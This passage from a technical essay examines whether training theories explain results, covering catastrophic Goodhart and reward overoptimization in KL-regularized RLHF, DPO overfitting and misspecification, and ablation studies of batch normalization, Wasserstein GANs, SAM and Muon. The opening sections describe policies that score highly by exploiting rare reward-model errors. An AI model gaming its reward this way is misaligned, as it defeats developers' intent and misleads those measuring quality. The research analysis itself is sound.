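With the power-law tail, no value of $\beta$ makes the penalty large enough to matter. The resulting policy scores extremely well but is almost the same as the reference model, apart from a few rare outputs whose huge rewards come from errors. Kwa and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed reward. If utility has a light tail, the policy's average utility is no higher than the reference model's.

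This failure follows from an assumption in the Bayesian derivation of the penalty. The formula for the best policy divides by $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, which the derivation assumes is finite. If the reward has a heavy tail, $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no best policy.

The formula also shows when errors are harmless. Because the reward is utility plus error, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the product of a utility factor and an error factor. If utility and error are independent, the utility factor favors useful outputs just as it would if the reward were perfect. Kwa and colleagues proved that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

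They then measured two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling, also scored 16,000 texts written mostly by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts, the most realistic inputs, were roughly normally distributed and so had a light tail. An outlier made it unclear whether its scores for random tokens did too.

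Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in reward for very little divergence, so the theory did not predict this failure for these two reward models.

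RLHF has a related failure, called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that as a policy drifts further from the reference model, its reward keeps rising but its true quality eventually falls. This shouldn't happen if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent.

They give an example of how dependent errors can defeat optimization even when they have light tails and average zero. In it, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre outputs (utility between −1 and 1). If the errors are normally distributed and twice as spread out as utility, nearly all of the highest rewards go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Choosing outputs with ever higher rewards then stops improving utility.

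The prediction about heavy tails is specific, and confirming it would be surprising if the theory were false, since most people would expect a policy with almost no KL divergence to be safe from reward errors. But Kwa's group trained no policy on a heavy-tailed reward, so they did not test the main prediction. A direct test would train the same model on two rewards, one with heavy-tailed errors and one with light-tailed ones. The theory would pass if only the heavy-tailed reward produced a policy with very high reward, little KL divergence and no gain in quality.

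The theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them, so a negative result would not refute it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. They expect more trouble if developers adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler's group did in some experiments. The way to increase reward without increasing divergence is then to make the errors more extreme while making them rarer or letting ordinary outputs get worse.

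They also proved, under slightly stronger assumptions, that a rule which keeps only outputs above a reward threshold has the same weakness when the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a shrinking $q$ is such a rule, so replacing the KL penalty with a quantilizer wouldn't restore useful optimization, although a fixed $q$ still limits the expected harm.

The theory offers some guidance, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. Developers who train with GRPO on problems with checkable answers, and score each answer 0 or 1, don't need to worry about this failure. Clipping an unbounded reward is riskier. Financial returns have heavy tails, so clipping a trading system's rewards would remove the size of its largest gains and losses from the training signal.

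### DPO and near-certain preferences

In October 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues predicted in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model becomes ineffective when labelers' preferences are nearly certain.

The problem comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO uses to convert preferences into rewards. If labelers prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, the reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap is 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 and infinite when $p$ is 1. An infinite reward gap outweighs any finite penalty, so the best policy never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of $\beta$.

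People rarely agree completely, but small samples often make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time. With only one label per pair, the recorded preference always looks certain.

Azar and colleagues expected ordinary RLHF to overfit less. Its separate reward model usually doesn't fit the labels perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. They therefore predicted both when DPO should overfit and which alternative should do better.

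They also proposed a variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), which pushes the gap between two answers toward $1/(2\beta)$ and no further. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and labelers always choose the same one. IPO gives that answer a probability of 0.62 with $\beta$ = 1 and 0.993 with $\beta$ = 0.1, while DPO pushes its probability toward 1 in both cases.

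The experiments used only small artificial problems. One had three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top answer for every $\beta$ tested, while IPO with a strong penalty stayed close to the reference policy.

Hugging Face trained *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model released in 2023, with DPO for three passes over a set of AI-ranked answers. According to its training log, the training loss was about 0.005 by the end, which means that the model typically gave the recorded choices a probability of about 99.5%. On held-out pairs the model picked the preferred answer 78% of the time, but its loss had risen from about 0.50 early in training to 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every pair.

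This is the overconfidence that Azar's group predicted, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Many classifiers become overconfident after several passes over the same examples, with or without a Bradley–Terry model. The model was also still useful despite the overfitting. According to Hugging Face, it was the highest-ranked chat model of its size on two benchmarks at release.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) tested whether preference training harms performance on other tasks. After training on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO models did significantly worse on tests of common sense and mathematics. The paper attributes this to a failure of KL regularization. IPO models also got worse, even though Azar's group designed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective when preferences are certain. Near-certain preferences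 therefore can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that both losses compare the policy with the reference model only on answers in the preference data, so neither directly constrains its behavior elsewhere. A third method, which added an explicit penalty for drift, maintained its scores.

### A failure that users saw first

The log of zephyr-7b-beta also shows that the preferred answers became less likely during training. DPO should make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, and many users assume that it will also raise the preferred answers' own probability. On the held-out data, the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from about −254 under the reference model to −299, while that of the rejected answers fell from −257 to −340. The gap widened by 38 in the right direction, but a typical preferred answer became less likely by a factor of more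 than $10^{19}$.

In the Hugging Face question *Why the chosen rewards are negative?*, GeneZC called this pattern "not that reasonable" and guessed that the trained model was concentrating on certain tokens. The DPO loss does allow the pattern. Lambert explains that DPO increases the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, which can grow while both answers become less likely.

Detailed explanations came later. *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness* (2024) credits a 2024 analysis by Pal and colleagues with tracing the problem to pairs of very similar answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes the fall as an empirical phenomenon that several papers had already noted, then gives another explanation. Theorists therefore explained the fall after it was observed rather than predicting it.

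A fall in the preferred answer's probability also may not always be a failure. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If labelers compared only the last two answers, the preferred answer's probability should fall from 0.33 to 0.24, because the first answer is better than both. The original derivation allows the preferred answer's probability to rise or fall, so neither result tests the derivation.

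A fall in the probability of the answers in the data does harm when that probability goes to bad answers that nobody compared. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs a case in which the data lack two important answers, and DPO wrongly assigns a high reward to an answer outside the data. There, the probability of every answer in the data falls if $\beta$ is below $1/(2\ln n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the threshold is 0.054. This condition is precise, but it comes from one constructed problem, so it doesn't give a safe value of $\beta$ for a language model.

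### When the network can't represent the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examined another assumption in the derivation of DPO, that the policy is a table in which training can set the probability of every answer separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others.

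Every policy implies a reward function, given by $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio to the reference model. DPO fits this implied reward function to the labels. Given enough data, it finds the true reward if the network can represent it. Otherwise, it finds the closest available fit, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of the first answer always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

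Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The labelers correctly prefer the first, so DPO increases $\theta$. With $\beta$ = 1, $\theta$ ends up near 1 and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second answer, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.84. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward could not lower the average, because staying at the reference model incurs no KL penalty and already gives an average reward of 2.

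This failure occurs even with unlimited, correctly labeled data. The analysis also implies, unlike the original derivation, that changing how often each pair appears should change the policy DPO learns, even if every labeler's preferences stay the same. The frequencies wouldn't matter if the policy were a table of probabilities and there were enough data.

An experimenter could test this on a language model by training several copies on the same prompts and answers, changing only the proportions of the comparisons, and checking whether the ranking of the answers changes in the predicted direction. The evidence for the mechanism so far is weaker. Gopalan's group designed a variant called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to make up for what the network cannot represent. They report that it consistently beat DPO on language-model tasks, but the extra variables might help for some other reason.

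People had already seen the preferred answer's probability fall before the theory predicted it. Reversed rankings and sensitivity to pair counts are better candidates for genuine predictions, though the proof covers them only for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

### When DPO and RLHF are supposed to diverge

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the reference model is good enough. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and let $\Delta r$ be their reward gap. The best policy for RLHF has

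$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, training raises the log-ratio by 10. If the reference model's log-ratio is −12, the best policy's is −2, so the best policy is still about seven times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data.

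The arithmetic is correct, but the claim about equivalence doesn't follow from it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of labels favor the better answer. With enough such labels, the DPO loss for this pair is lowest when $\beta(\delta - \delta_{\text{ref}})$ = 1. So $\delta$ = −2, the same as with RLHF, and one of the paper's own appendices gives this optimum for DPO.

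The proof of divergence covers only labels that favor the better answer. Increasing the gap $\delta$ then always lowers the loss, so DPO keeps widening it without limit. This is true for every pair, whether or not the reference model meets the paper's condition.

| Reference log-ratio | Best log-ratio for RLHF | Best for DPO, 73% of labels favor the better answer | Best for DPO, all labels favor the better answer |
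|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 5 | Infinite |
| −12 | −2 | −2 | Infinite |

In the table, the certainty of the labels separates DPO from RLHF, and Azar's group identified this condition in 2023. Both methods are limited because the reference model determines whether their shared optimum favors the worse answer.

Yang's group also measured how often their condition fails. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and $\beta$ = 0.1, it failed on 45.5% of pairs. This figure is hard to interpret. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies a reward gap of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, labelers would have preferred the better answer just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on some other scale. The reference log-ratios also depend heavily on length because they sum over tokens, and their standard deviation was 47. That is so much larger than 0.20 that the 45.5%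 mostly reflects how often the reference model gave the rejected answer a higher probability.

In their most direct experiment, they deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran DPO on the rest and compared it with their own fix, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the loss to push $\delta$ above zero. The table gives win rates on a chatbot benchmark, corrected for answer length.

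| Share of data used to damage the reference model | Pairs that violate the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

DPO did badly, as the paper predicted, but a worse starting model would probably hurt DPO under any theory. The more damaged models also had less data for preference training. And DPO's score rose slightly between the last two rows, even though violations became more common.

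In a further comparison, the experimenters replaced every negative reference log-ratio with zero and otherwise used the ordinary DPO loss, so the loss never had a negative target. On an undamaged reference model, this version scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. If negative targets were the main problem, removing them should have given most of CPO's benefit. The paper reports no ordinary DPO score from the same judge and reference model, so it is unclear whether removing them helped at all.

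The paper's argument about slow training is more plausible. DPO's gradient for a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, so training may stall while $\delta$ is still negative. The size of this effect depends on the reference log-ratio. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.23 by the time $\delta$ reaches zero if the reference log-ratio is −12, and to 0.009 if it is −47. In the experiments, many pairs improved on the reference model under DPO but still had a negative $\delta$, while CPO moved most of them above zero.

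### Misjudging a predicted failure

A toy problem can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't establish what will happen in a language model. In Azar's toy problem, the three answers had no shared structure, and training ran until it had nearly converged. Developers usually stop DPO after one to three passes over the data, and a network that learns from one prompt also changes its answers to others. Either difference could weaken the failure or make it worse, so the evaluator still needs to estimate how large it would be at normal settings.

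Another mistake is to accept a condition so vague that no result could contradict it. A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range, which is sensible but leaves room for judgment. They also list several ways to reconcile their light-tailed measurements with overoptimization: the errors may depend on utility, a better search might find heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than open ones. Any of these could be true. Testing the theory would require choosing the measurement and the cutoff before checking whether training failed.

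Evaluators can also wrongly credit the original theory with its critics' predictions. Azar's, Gopalan's and Yang's groups analyzed DPO after Rafailov and colleagues had published it, and Kwa's group studied the KL penalty years after Ziegler's group had used it. An explicit derivation deserves some credit for making its assumptions easy to check. But a critic's successful prediction is not evidence that the designers understood their method's limits or that the theory led them to the method.

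A successful critique can even count against the original justification. If the KL term has little effect when preferences look certain, and models trained on such preferences still do well, then something other than the KL-regularized objective must account for much of their success. Early stopping and a small learning rate are obvious candidates. Kwa's group similarly argues that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so well, because the penalty can't guarantee good results when reward errors have heavy tails or depend on utility.

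## Removing the property that the theory credits

An explanation of a training technique usually credits its benefit to a particular property, such as a flat loss surface or an accurate estimate of some distance. A removal experiment destroys that property while keeping the rest of the technique, then measures whether the benefit remains. If it does, the benefit didn't depend on the property in that setting. Some repair experiments instead strengthen the property and measure whether results improve.

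These experiments address the explanation question directly, because the experimenter changes the supposed cause. They need several controls:

1. The benefit has to exist in the test set-up. In the comparison in *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026), which used no weight decay, Muon had no significant advantage over AdamW. Removing part of Muon there would reveal little about why it does better elsewhere.
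2. The experimenter measures the property to confirm that it is gone.
3. As in a repair experiment, nothing else changes and each version gets its own hyperparameter search.
4. A model without the technique receives the same damage, which shows how severe the damage is.

A benefit that remains after the property is removed is more informative than one that disappears, because training rarely stays good by accident, whereas almost any drastic change can make it worse.

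### Batch normalization and shifting activations

For each unit in a network, batch normalization subtracts the mean activation over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Its inventors credited it with reducing internal covariate shift. They reasoned that if the mean and variance of a layer's inputs stayed fixed, the layer would not have to keep adapting to changes in earlier layers.

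Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, reintroduced shifts in the layer inputs. They trained three versions of a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10: a plain network, one with batch normalization, and one with random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a distribution that changed at every training step, so the inputs to each layer kept shifting. They measured less stable activations in the noisy network than in the plain one, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain one. Adding the same noise to a plain network prevented it from training at all.

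That last control shows that the noise was severe, but it is also consistent with a modified theory. Shifts evidently do harm when nothing corrects them, so batch normalization might help networks tolerate shifts, whereas the original explanation was that it helps by preventing them.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested a broader definition of covariate shift, in case mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. They computed a layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers took their training step, and used the difference to measure how much the layer's task had changed. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had at least as much covariate shift as plain ones. In 25-layer linear networks, the normalized version trained far better than the plain one, even though its two gradients were almost uncorrelated and the plain version had almost no shift.

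Santurkar's group instead proposed that batch normalization smooths the loss, so the gradient changes less as the weights move and larger steps are safe. Early in training, the gradient was nearly a hundred times more stable along a step with batch normalization than without it. Other ways of normalizing, such as dividing by the average absolute activation, gave similar smoothness and performance, even though they produced larger shifts than no normalization. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states the smoothing effect as a proposition that guarantees a large reduction in the gradient only in some situations, such as when the learned scale is smaller than the batch's standard deviation.

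The experimental evidence for smoothing is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift because it is correlational. Smoothness and fast training occurred together under several kinds of normalization. A removal experiment would have to make the loss rough again while keeping the normalization.

*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a later account of batch normalization in residual networks, whose shortcut connections let signals skip blocks of layers. Normalization makes most blocks contribute little at first, so the network starts out effectively shallow. Researchers removed the normalization, imitated this effect by changing the initial weights or adding an adjustable number to the residual connection, and got similar results. This is good evidence for the account in residual networks, but the account can't explain the 2018 results, because that classifier had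 no shortcuts.

### Wasserstein GANs and a closer approximation

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. With a perfect discriminator, the original GAN minimizes a divergence that stays at its maximum for as long as the real and generated distributions don't overlap, so the generator gets no useful gradient. In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed replacing that divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance falls steadily as the distributions approach each other. It also equals

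$$W(P, Q) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f(x)],$$

where the maximum is over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator, which researchers call the critic, approximates the best $f$. A popular version adds a penalty that keeps the critic's slope near 1.

If the Wasserstein distance were the source of the improvement, estimating it more accurately should give better images. In 2019, Anton Mallasto and colleagues used a method called the c-transform to estimate the distance between batches more accurately, and the images got worse. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues investigated why in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021).

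Part of the problem is that the distance between two small batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the full distributions. Suppose a dataset has three images, each 1 away from the other two, and each batch holds one image. A perfect generator outputs the three at random. It matches the real image a third of the time, so the average batch distance is 0.67. A generator that always outputs the blurred average of the three is 0.58 away from each of them, so its average batch distance is lower. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect on real data, where a generator that output actual samples had a larger average batch distance than one that output only the centers of clusters.

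Sampling does not fully explain the poor images, because they remained poor with a variant of the distance that needs far fewer samples to estimate. Stanczuk and colleagues mainly blame the distance's reliance on comparing images pixel by pixel, which doesn't correspond well to how similar they look.

Earlier work suggests two other explanations for why Wasserstein GANs did well. Limiting the critic's slope may stabilize training regardless of which distance the theory uses. Good hyperparameters may also have helped Wasserstein GANs in the original comparisons, since a large 2017 study found that ordinary GANs could perform about as well with the right settings.

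The experiment with the c-transform does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The c-transform made the distance more accurate, but it also removed the limit on the critic's slope, and losing that limit could account for some of the damage. The results still show that an accurate distance was not sufficient for good images. The theory also deserves credit for leading the designers to the slope limit.

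### Sharpness-aware minimization

Researchers have long observed that networks often do better on new data when they end training in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced, seeks out such regions. For weights $w$ and $n$ training examples with losses $\ell_i$, the sharpness is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_i(w+\delta) - \ell_i(w)\big],$$

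the largest rise in average loss within a radius $\rho$. At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short way uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

Foret's group justified SAM with a proof that bounds the error on new data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that the proof concerns random changes to the weights. The proof then replaces the average loss under random changes with the loss under the worst change to match SAM, which loosens the bound. The code departs further from the proof by finding a separate worst change for each small batch instead of one for the whole dataset.

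A small example shows how the three quantities differ. Suppose a single weight moves by $\delta$, which is either 1 or $-1$, and two training examples have losses $3 + 2\delta$ and $3 - \delta$. Under random moves, the average loss is 3. The worst shared move is up, which gives an average of 3.5. If each example gets its own worst move, the average is 4.5. A larger quantity makes a looser bound, so the theory would rank random moves first and the small-batch version last.

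Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared these options with ordinary training on two residual networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Every run used a batch size of 128 and the same data augmentation.

| Change to the weights | Loss in the example | Bound | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.0 | Tightest | Marginal improvement |
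| Worst for the whole dataset | 3.5 | Looser | No substantial improvement |
| Worst for each small batch | 4.5 | Loosest | Substantial improvement |

The bound's ranking is therefore almost the reverse of the real one. Only the version furthest from the theorem helps much.

The researchers tested whether flatness could explain SAM even if the bound doesn't, by measuring the sharpness of several trained networks that all fit the training data perfectly. A network trained by SAM with batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained normally with batches of 128 but had higher test error (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100). They measured sharpness separately on batches of 128 examples, which should have favored the theory, because earlier work had found that this version predicts test error better. No choice of radius made sharpness rank all the networks correctly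 by test error.

These networks also differed in batch size, so the comparison doesn't rule out that flatness helps when everything else is equal. Among networks trained with the same batch size, the flatter one had the lower test error. But the comparison across batch sizes does refute the stronger idea that flatness alone determines how well a network generalizes.

The opposite experiment was to find the worst change to the weights more accurately. SAM takes one uphill step, which can find as little as a tenth of the sharpness that 100 steps find. Taking ten steps during training brought no noticeable improvement. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05, because more accurate steps raise the loss more within the same radius. Keeping the radius at 0.1 would have made the more accurate search look harmful, so each version needs its own tuning.

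Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ruled out an interaction with batch normalization. Small batches give noisier normalization, which can itself improve generalization, but SAM with small batches still helped in networks that normalize each example separately.

They attribute SAM's benefit to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data. For diagonal linear networks, a very simple kind of model, they proved that SAM reaches solutions that generalize better than those of gradient descent on a certain class of problems, and that the advantage is greater when the worst change to the weights is computed separately for each example. Unlike the original bound, this explanation correctly predicts that smaller batches help, though the proof doesn't cover realistic networks.

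### Muon and exact orthogonalization

Muon's update is steepest descent under the spectral norm only if all its singular values are equal. The code makes them roughly equal by applying the polynomial $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ to each singular value $s$ five times. Keller Jordan's group found that the values could end up anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 without harming the loss curve, so they chose coefficients that raise small singular values faster.

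Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, asked whether optimizers that follow the spectral direction more exactly also perform better. They compared Muon with SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo that rotates the gradient into a basis computed from past gradients, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. They used each optimizer to train a language model with 162 million parameters for 10,000 steps. All runs used the same initial weights and data order, and they tuned the learning rate, weight decay and averaging constants separately for each optimizer. The table gives the ratio of the update's largest singular value to its average singular value, which is 1 for an exact spectral step.

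| Optimizer | Largest singular value ÷ average | Validation loss | Training time relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | About 12 | 2.982 | 1.0 |
| Muon | Close to 1 | 2.964 | 1.07 |
| SOAP | 2 to 3 | 2.939 | 3.1 |

SOAP beat Muon even though it followed the spectral direction less exactly. It also used far more computation, but a version that needs less, because it updates its basis every 100 steps instead of every 10, reached 2.946 in 1.2 times Adam's training time.

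SOAP and Muon differ in many ways, so comparing them isn't a clean removal experiment. Frans and colleagues offer better-controlled evidence for their explanation, variance adaptation, which means taking smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. They compared pairs of optimizers that differ mainly in this respect. Adding variance adaptation to Muon lowered the loss from 2.964 to 2.950. Adam, which has variance adaptation, reached a loss of 2.982, compared with 3.006 for a version that uses only the sign of each entry. Frans and colleagues don't reject the spectral theory. They found that equalizing the singular values helped consistently but accounts for only part of the gain.

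Making orthogonalization more exact has had mixed results. Frans and colleagues gave Muon more Newton–Schulz steps, but the improvement leveled off before Muon matched SOAP. *The Polar Express* (2025) presents polynomials that orthogonalize more accurately with the same amount of compute, and these gave a lower validation loss than two earlier choices on small and large versions of GPT-2. This result favors the theory, but more accurate polynomials also raise the smallest singular values more, so the improvement may not come from exactness itself.

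#### Random singular values

Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) designed a more drastic test in *Muon is Not That Special*. Their optimizer, Kaon, keeps the gradient's directions but effectively randomizes its singular values. It replaces Muon's polynomial with $4.1\,s(1-s^2)^2$, which behaves chaotically when applied repeatedly. After five steps and a final rescaling, Kaon turns singular values of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.3 into about 0.83, 0.13 and 0.34, while Muon turns them into 0.47, 0.71 and 1.08.

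Another of their optimizers, Freon, replaces each singular value $s$ with $s^{1-2c}$, up to an overall scale. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent and $c = 1/2$ gives exact Muon. Setting $c = 2/3$ reverses the order of the singular values, so weaker directions get larger steps. For example, singular values of 3 and 0.1 become 0.69 and 2.15.

Shumaylov and colleagues proved that steepest descent cannot reverse the order of the singular values under any norm that depends only on those values. Kaon and the reversed versions of Freon are therefore not steepest descent under any such norm, including the spectral norm. Both still closely matched Muon on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

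They also compared the optimizers in the NanoGPT set-up, with three random seeds. The initial search selected the highest matrix learning rate in its range for every optimizer, which suggests that the range ended too low. A second sweep covered a much wider range for all of them, so the comparison doesn't depend on the first search.

Their explanation is about step size. For a step of size $\alpha$ in a given direction, they write the change in loss as

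$$-\Phi\left(\gamma - \frac{\alpha\lambda}{2}\right)\alpha\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction, $\gamma$ measures how well progress on the current batch carries over to the whole dataset, and $\Phi$ sets the scale of the possible improvement. If the curvature is roughly constant, the best step size is $\gamma/\lambda$. Half that step gives 75% of the possible improvement, twice that step gives none, and three times that step increases the loss.

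In a simple regression model, gradient descent beats spectral descent if each uses the best step size at every step. But the best step size varies greatly during training for gradient descent and stays almost constant for spectral descent. Since people train with preset learning rates, Muon, a form of spectral descent, can come close to its best performance, while gradient descent can't. Shumaylov and colleagues acknowledge that they can calculate these quantities only after a run, so their account can explain past results but can't predict which optimizer will do well.

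*Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) also links Muon's success to step size. It finds that when the singular values are flattened, an average singular value limits the learning rate instead of the largest one. Approximate flattening could provide much of this benefit.

### When the experiment misses the property

Kaon removes the equality of Muon's singular values, but Muon's success may depend on a weaker property that Kaon keeps. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, looked for such a property by orthogonalizing only the singular values above or below a threshold. Their language model was a 12-layer transformer based on the NanoGPT speedrun.

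| Singular values set to 1 | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| All (Muon) | 3.280 |
| All except the few largest | 3.309 |
| About the largest 28% | 3.425 |
| About the largest 1% | 3.875 |
| None (momentum rescaled as a whole) | 3.591 |

The largest 28% of singular values accounted for 96% of the momentum's squared size, but orthogonalizing only those left the model performing well short of one trained with Muon. Raising the learning rate made such versions worse, so small steps did not cause the gap. All the singular values in this model were far below 1, so orthogonalization could only enlarge them. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that Muon does better because it makes small but useful directions large enough to train on.

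Kaon also enlarges small singular values. Near zero, its five steps multiply a singular value by about 990, compared with 485 for Muon. Shumaylov's third optimizer, TruncatedSGD, removes the largest singular values and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. It performed better than gradient descent but much worse than Muon, as Goyal and Ramkumar's account would predict. Kaon is therefore strong evidence that Muon does not need to make singular values equal, but not that it can work without enlarging the small ones.

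A property may also matter only up to a threshold. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, kept a chosen share of the directions, those with the largest singular values, set those values to 1, and discarded the rest. On models with 77 to 354 million parameters, keeping 90% of the directions worked as well as full Muon, and keeping half was only slightly worse. Keeping a quarter made training use text 10–20% less efficiently, and keeping a tenth made it use text about 50% less efficiently. A large gap remained when they used full Muon for the first 125 or 250 steps and then switched to a tenth, so a slow start does not fully explain the loss.

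An experimenter who compared only 90% with 100% would have found no effect and might have concluded that orthogonalization is unimportant. Removing the property by degrees guards against this mistake. Muon's tolerance for errors of 0.3 likewise shows only that small departures from exact orthogonalization are harmless.

Together, these studies suggest that the middle of the spectrum matters most. Muon still works without special treatment of the few largest singular values, and dropping the half of the directions with the smallest singular values does little harm. Shumaylov and colleagues also observed that gradients from different batches agree most in the middle of the spectrum, which would explain why large steps there help.

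#### Small models and short runs

The same experiment can support crediting different properties on different tasks. When Goyal and Ramkumar repeated their experiment on a small image classifier, most singular values were above 1, so orthogonalization mainly shrank them. Orthogonalizing only the values above 1 matched Muon, while orthogonalizing only the small ones gave about the same accuracy as ordinary momentum. Someone who had tested only the classifier would have credited Muon's success to shrinking large directions. The classifier runs used the same learning rate for every optimizer, so unequal tuning may account for part of the difference.

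Short runs can also mislead, because they could underestimate the value of exactness. According to *What’s Muon?*, a post about choosing Newton–Schulz polynomials, lifting small singular values quickly matters more early in training, while keeping the final values close together matters more in long runs.

Muon's code may lose the spectral property by itself very late in training. The code divides the momentum by its size plus a constant of $10^{-7}$, which prevents division by zero. If the gradient shrinks far below the constant, the division no longer normalizes it, and the update becomes proportional to the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that on linear classification problems with separable classes, Muon with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps ends up with the same solution as gradient descent rather than the one the spectral theory predicts.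 Language models are unlikely to reach this stage. In Goyal and Ramkumar's runs, the momentum was typically thousands of times larger than the constant.

Model size is a greater concern, because the accuracy of Newton–Schulz depends on how small the singular values are. Magakyan and colleagues tracked them in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers, the normalized singular values scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.25, but in some late layers the exponent reached −0.96. If these trends continued, a model a thousand times larger would have singular values about 6 times smaller in most layers and up to 760 times smaller in some late layers. Five Newton–Schulz steps would then leave many late-layer directions almost untouched. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten steps, while experiments on small models commonly use five.

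## Whether practitioners keep to the theory when experiments disagree

When an experiment contradicts a theory, the people who use the technique can either follow the theory or do what worked. Their choice bears on the guidance question. If developers set a theory aside whenever following it would reduce performance, they are not using it for guidance, even if their papers still cite it.

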